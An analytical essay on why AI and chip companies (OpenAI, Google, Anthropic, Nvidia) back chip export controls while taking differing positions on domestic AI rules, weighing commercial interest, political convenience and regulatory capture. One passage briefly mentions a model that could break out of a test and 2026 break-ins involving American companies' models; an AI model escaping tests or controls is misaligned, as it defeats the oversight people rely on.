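| OpenAI asks for binding duties at home, 2026 | No, unless they hold back rivals | Yes | Partly |
| OpenAI goes quiet on chip controls, then supports them, autumn 2026 | Only the silence | Only the support | Yes |

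Commercial interest best explains the positions of companies that sell chips or cloud services. Political convenience doesn't explain Nvidia's position, since it fought a Biden rule and then a Trump order, and it explains Anthropic's even less. A "yes" in one column is weak evidence for that explanation when another column also has a "yes", as with Anthropic's support for chip controls.

### Google's doubts about export controls

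Google has reason to want its Chinese competitors in frontier AI to have fewer chips, but as a cloud company it also has reason to dislike limits on where it can build. In its March 2025 submission, Google objected to the burden on cloud providers and asked for better enforcement against smugglers, which is roughly what a company with both businesses would want. Google was mainly criticising limits on sales to friendly countries, so its submission is not strong evidence that it wanted China to have more chips.

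Google's silence on the GAIN AI Act may have a commercial explanation too. Google relies mostly on TPUs, so a shortage of Nvidia chips hurts OpenAI and Meta more than it hurts Google. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, a bill that sent more Nvidia chips to American buyers would have lowered its rivals' costs. But Nvidia's Chinese sales also compete with TPUs for manufacturing capacity, so Google could also have had a reason to support the bill. Both explanations are guesses and deserve little weight without evidence from inside the company.

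Google's stake in Anthropic does not seem to have aligned the two companies' policy positions. Fortune (2026) put the stake at roughly 14%, worth about $135 billion. Anthropic quit the trade group ITI over the chip bills, while Google remained a member.

### OpenAI's changes within one year

From May 2026 onwards, OpenAI kept asking for stricter domestic rules, while its support for chip export controls faded and then returned.

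Political convenience explains the chip record best, because OpenAI's support returned only once the politics had turned against Nvidia.

Political convenience explains less of the record on domestic rules. OpenAI asked for mandatory evaluations in June, when Trump's executive order ruled out mandatory licensing. If it had only wanted to please the White House, it could have praised the order and asked for nothing more. It may have been trying to please Congress and the states instead, but political convenience can explain almost any position if any politician's approval counts. Growing concern about the models explains the August request better, though OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation after the Hugging Face break-in.

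### Anthropic's support for both kinds of rule

Anthropic's positions are the hardest to explain by political convenience. The company asked a deregulating administration for tighter chip controls and opposed the moratorium on state laws, and White House officials complained about it.

Anthropic's support for chip controls does suit its business. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company's S-1 lists $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. Commitments that large leave Anthropic vulnerable to a cheaper competitor, because it has to pay for the capacity whether or not customers come. Limits on foreign construction also do it little harm. Anthropic has said that most of the new compute from one large expansion would be in the United States. Its reported $10 billion deal is for capacity in Norway, which even the AI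 Diffusion Rule placed in the top tier.

The dispute centers on Anthropic's domestic proposals. David Sacks called them regulatory capture, and under Peltzman's version of that theory they could be capture even if they made AI safer. Anthropic already has evaluators, safety staff and plenty of money, and its proposed waiting period could protect a company that is ahead.

However, Anthropic would be one of the first companies bound by the rules. In Mowshowitz's reading of its S-1, Anthropic's business plan centers on "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. The November proposal would slow that work. A company would not normally ask the government to restrict the work its future depends on just to hinder some start-ups.

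But a rule that binds Anthropic first could still hurt smaller competitors more, because a company with $131 billion in hand can survive a 90-day wait that might ruin one of them. Mowshowitz also notes that the filing commits Anthropic to slowing down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic could believe in the danger and still set that condition, since slowing alone would just give the lead to someone else, but it has not offered to fall behind.

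Knowing whether Anthropic was ahead also doesn't help much, because commercial interest can explain the proposal either way. If Anthropic was behind, as Mowshowitz thinks it was for part of the third quarter, the wait would hold back the leader.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weak evidence that Anthropic believes it, because companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic's decision to turn away customers in 2025 is better evidence, because it cost the company revenue.

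### Is the asymmetry inconsistent?

Denying compute to China is consistent with opposing compute-based duties at home. The best argument for treating them differently is that an American court can order OpenAI to hand over documents, pay damages or stop, but can do none of this to the Chinese military. The United States therefore has to act before any harm occurs, by controlling what the Chinese military can buy. At home, the government can wait for evidence of a particular harm and write a rule to fit.

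Other technologies also face export controls without matching domestic rules. American companies can buy advanced machine tools freely but need a licence to send some of them to China. The danger comes from who owns the tool, and the export rule is not generally thought to oblige Congress to regulate every American factory.

The United States, by contrast, controls the export of dangerous pathogens and also makes its own laboratories register and follow safety rules, because a leak can kill people whichever country the laboratory belongs to. Frontier AI seems to have both kinds of danger. A hostile army could use a powerful model, but a model that helps strangers make weapons, or breaks out of a test, is dangerous even when it is in the United States. The models behind the break-ins disclosed in 2026 belonged to American companies.

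A company that wants to deny China chips because of what very large training runs can produce should explain what will happen when it produces the same thing at home. It should also address theft, as Anthropic recognised in its March 2025 filing. A company that supports chip controls only because of the Chinese military has less to explain, but it still has to address theft.

The explanation could rely on capability tests, audits or liability instead of a compute threshold, or on the argument that existing law is good enough. OpenAI's voluntary partnership of March 2025 was a thin answer, and its June 2026 plan was much better.

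Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls have pushed China to build a cheaper, more independent AI industry. They also argue that domestic US rules would not hand China the AI race, because China already regulates AI. Developers there must pass a security assessment and register a public-facing model before releasing it, and they had done so for more than 700 large models by the end of 2025.

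This usefully corrects the claim that only Americans would have to follow rules. It is less relevant to catastrophic risks, because the paper gives no evidence that the Chinese assessments test for them. The paper's case against chip controls is weaker. It treats the popularity of cheap Chinese models as a sign that the controls failed, but many customers choose a model for its price, and the controls were meant to limit the most capable systems. Still, if the paper is right about both policies, a company that supports chip controls but opposes domestic rules could be consistent and still be wrong about both.

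### Why motive does not settle the policy

A company's claims about export controls can be true even if it profits from the policy it supports, just as Sunday closing laws could reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers profited from them. Anthropic's interest in a larger supply of chips has no effect on how many good chips Huawei can make, and Nvidia's interest in selling to China does not make Huang wrong about dependence. A sincere belief can also produce a bad policy. Anthropic could be honest about the danger and still propose a waiting period that only protects whoever is ahead.

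Motive matters more when outsiders have to take a company's word for something. For example, only OpenAI and Anthropic can see most of the evidence that Chinese developers copy their models, and both would gain if Congress believed them, so the right response is to ask for the evidence. Motive also helps predict how long a company's support will last. The sponsors of the chip bills had reason to think about this when OpenAI went quiet.

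Knowing a company's commercial interest can show legislators which parts of a bill to examine. Microsoft and Amazon had an obvious interest in the part of the GAIN AI Act that would have let them send chips abroad without a licence. A senator who liked giving American buyers priority could have accepted the companies' support and still struck out the exemption.
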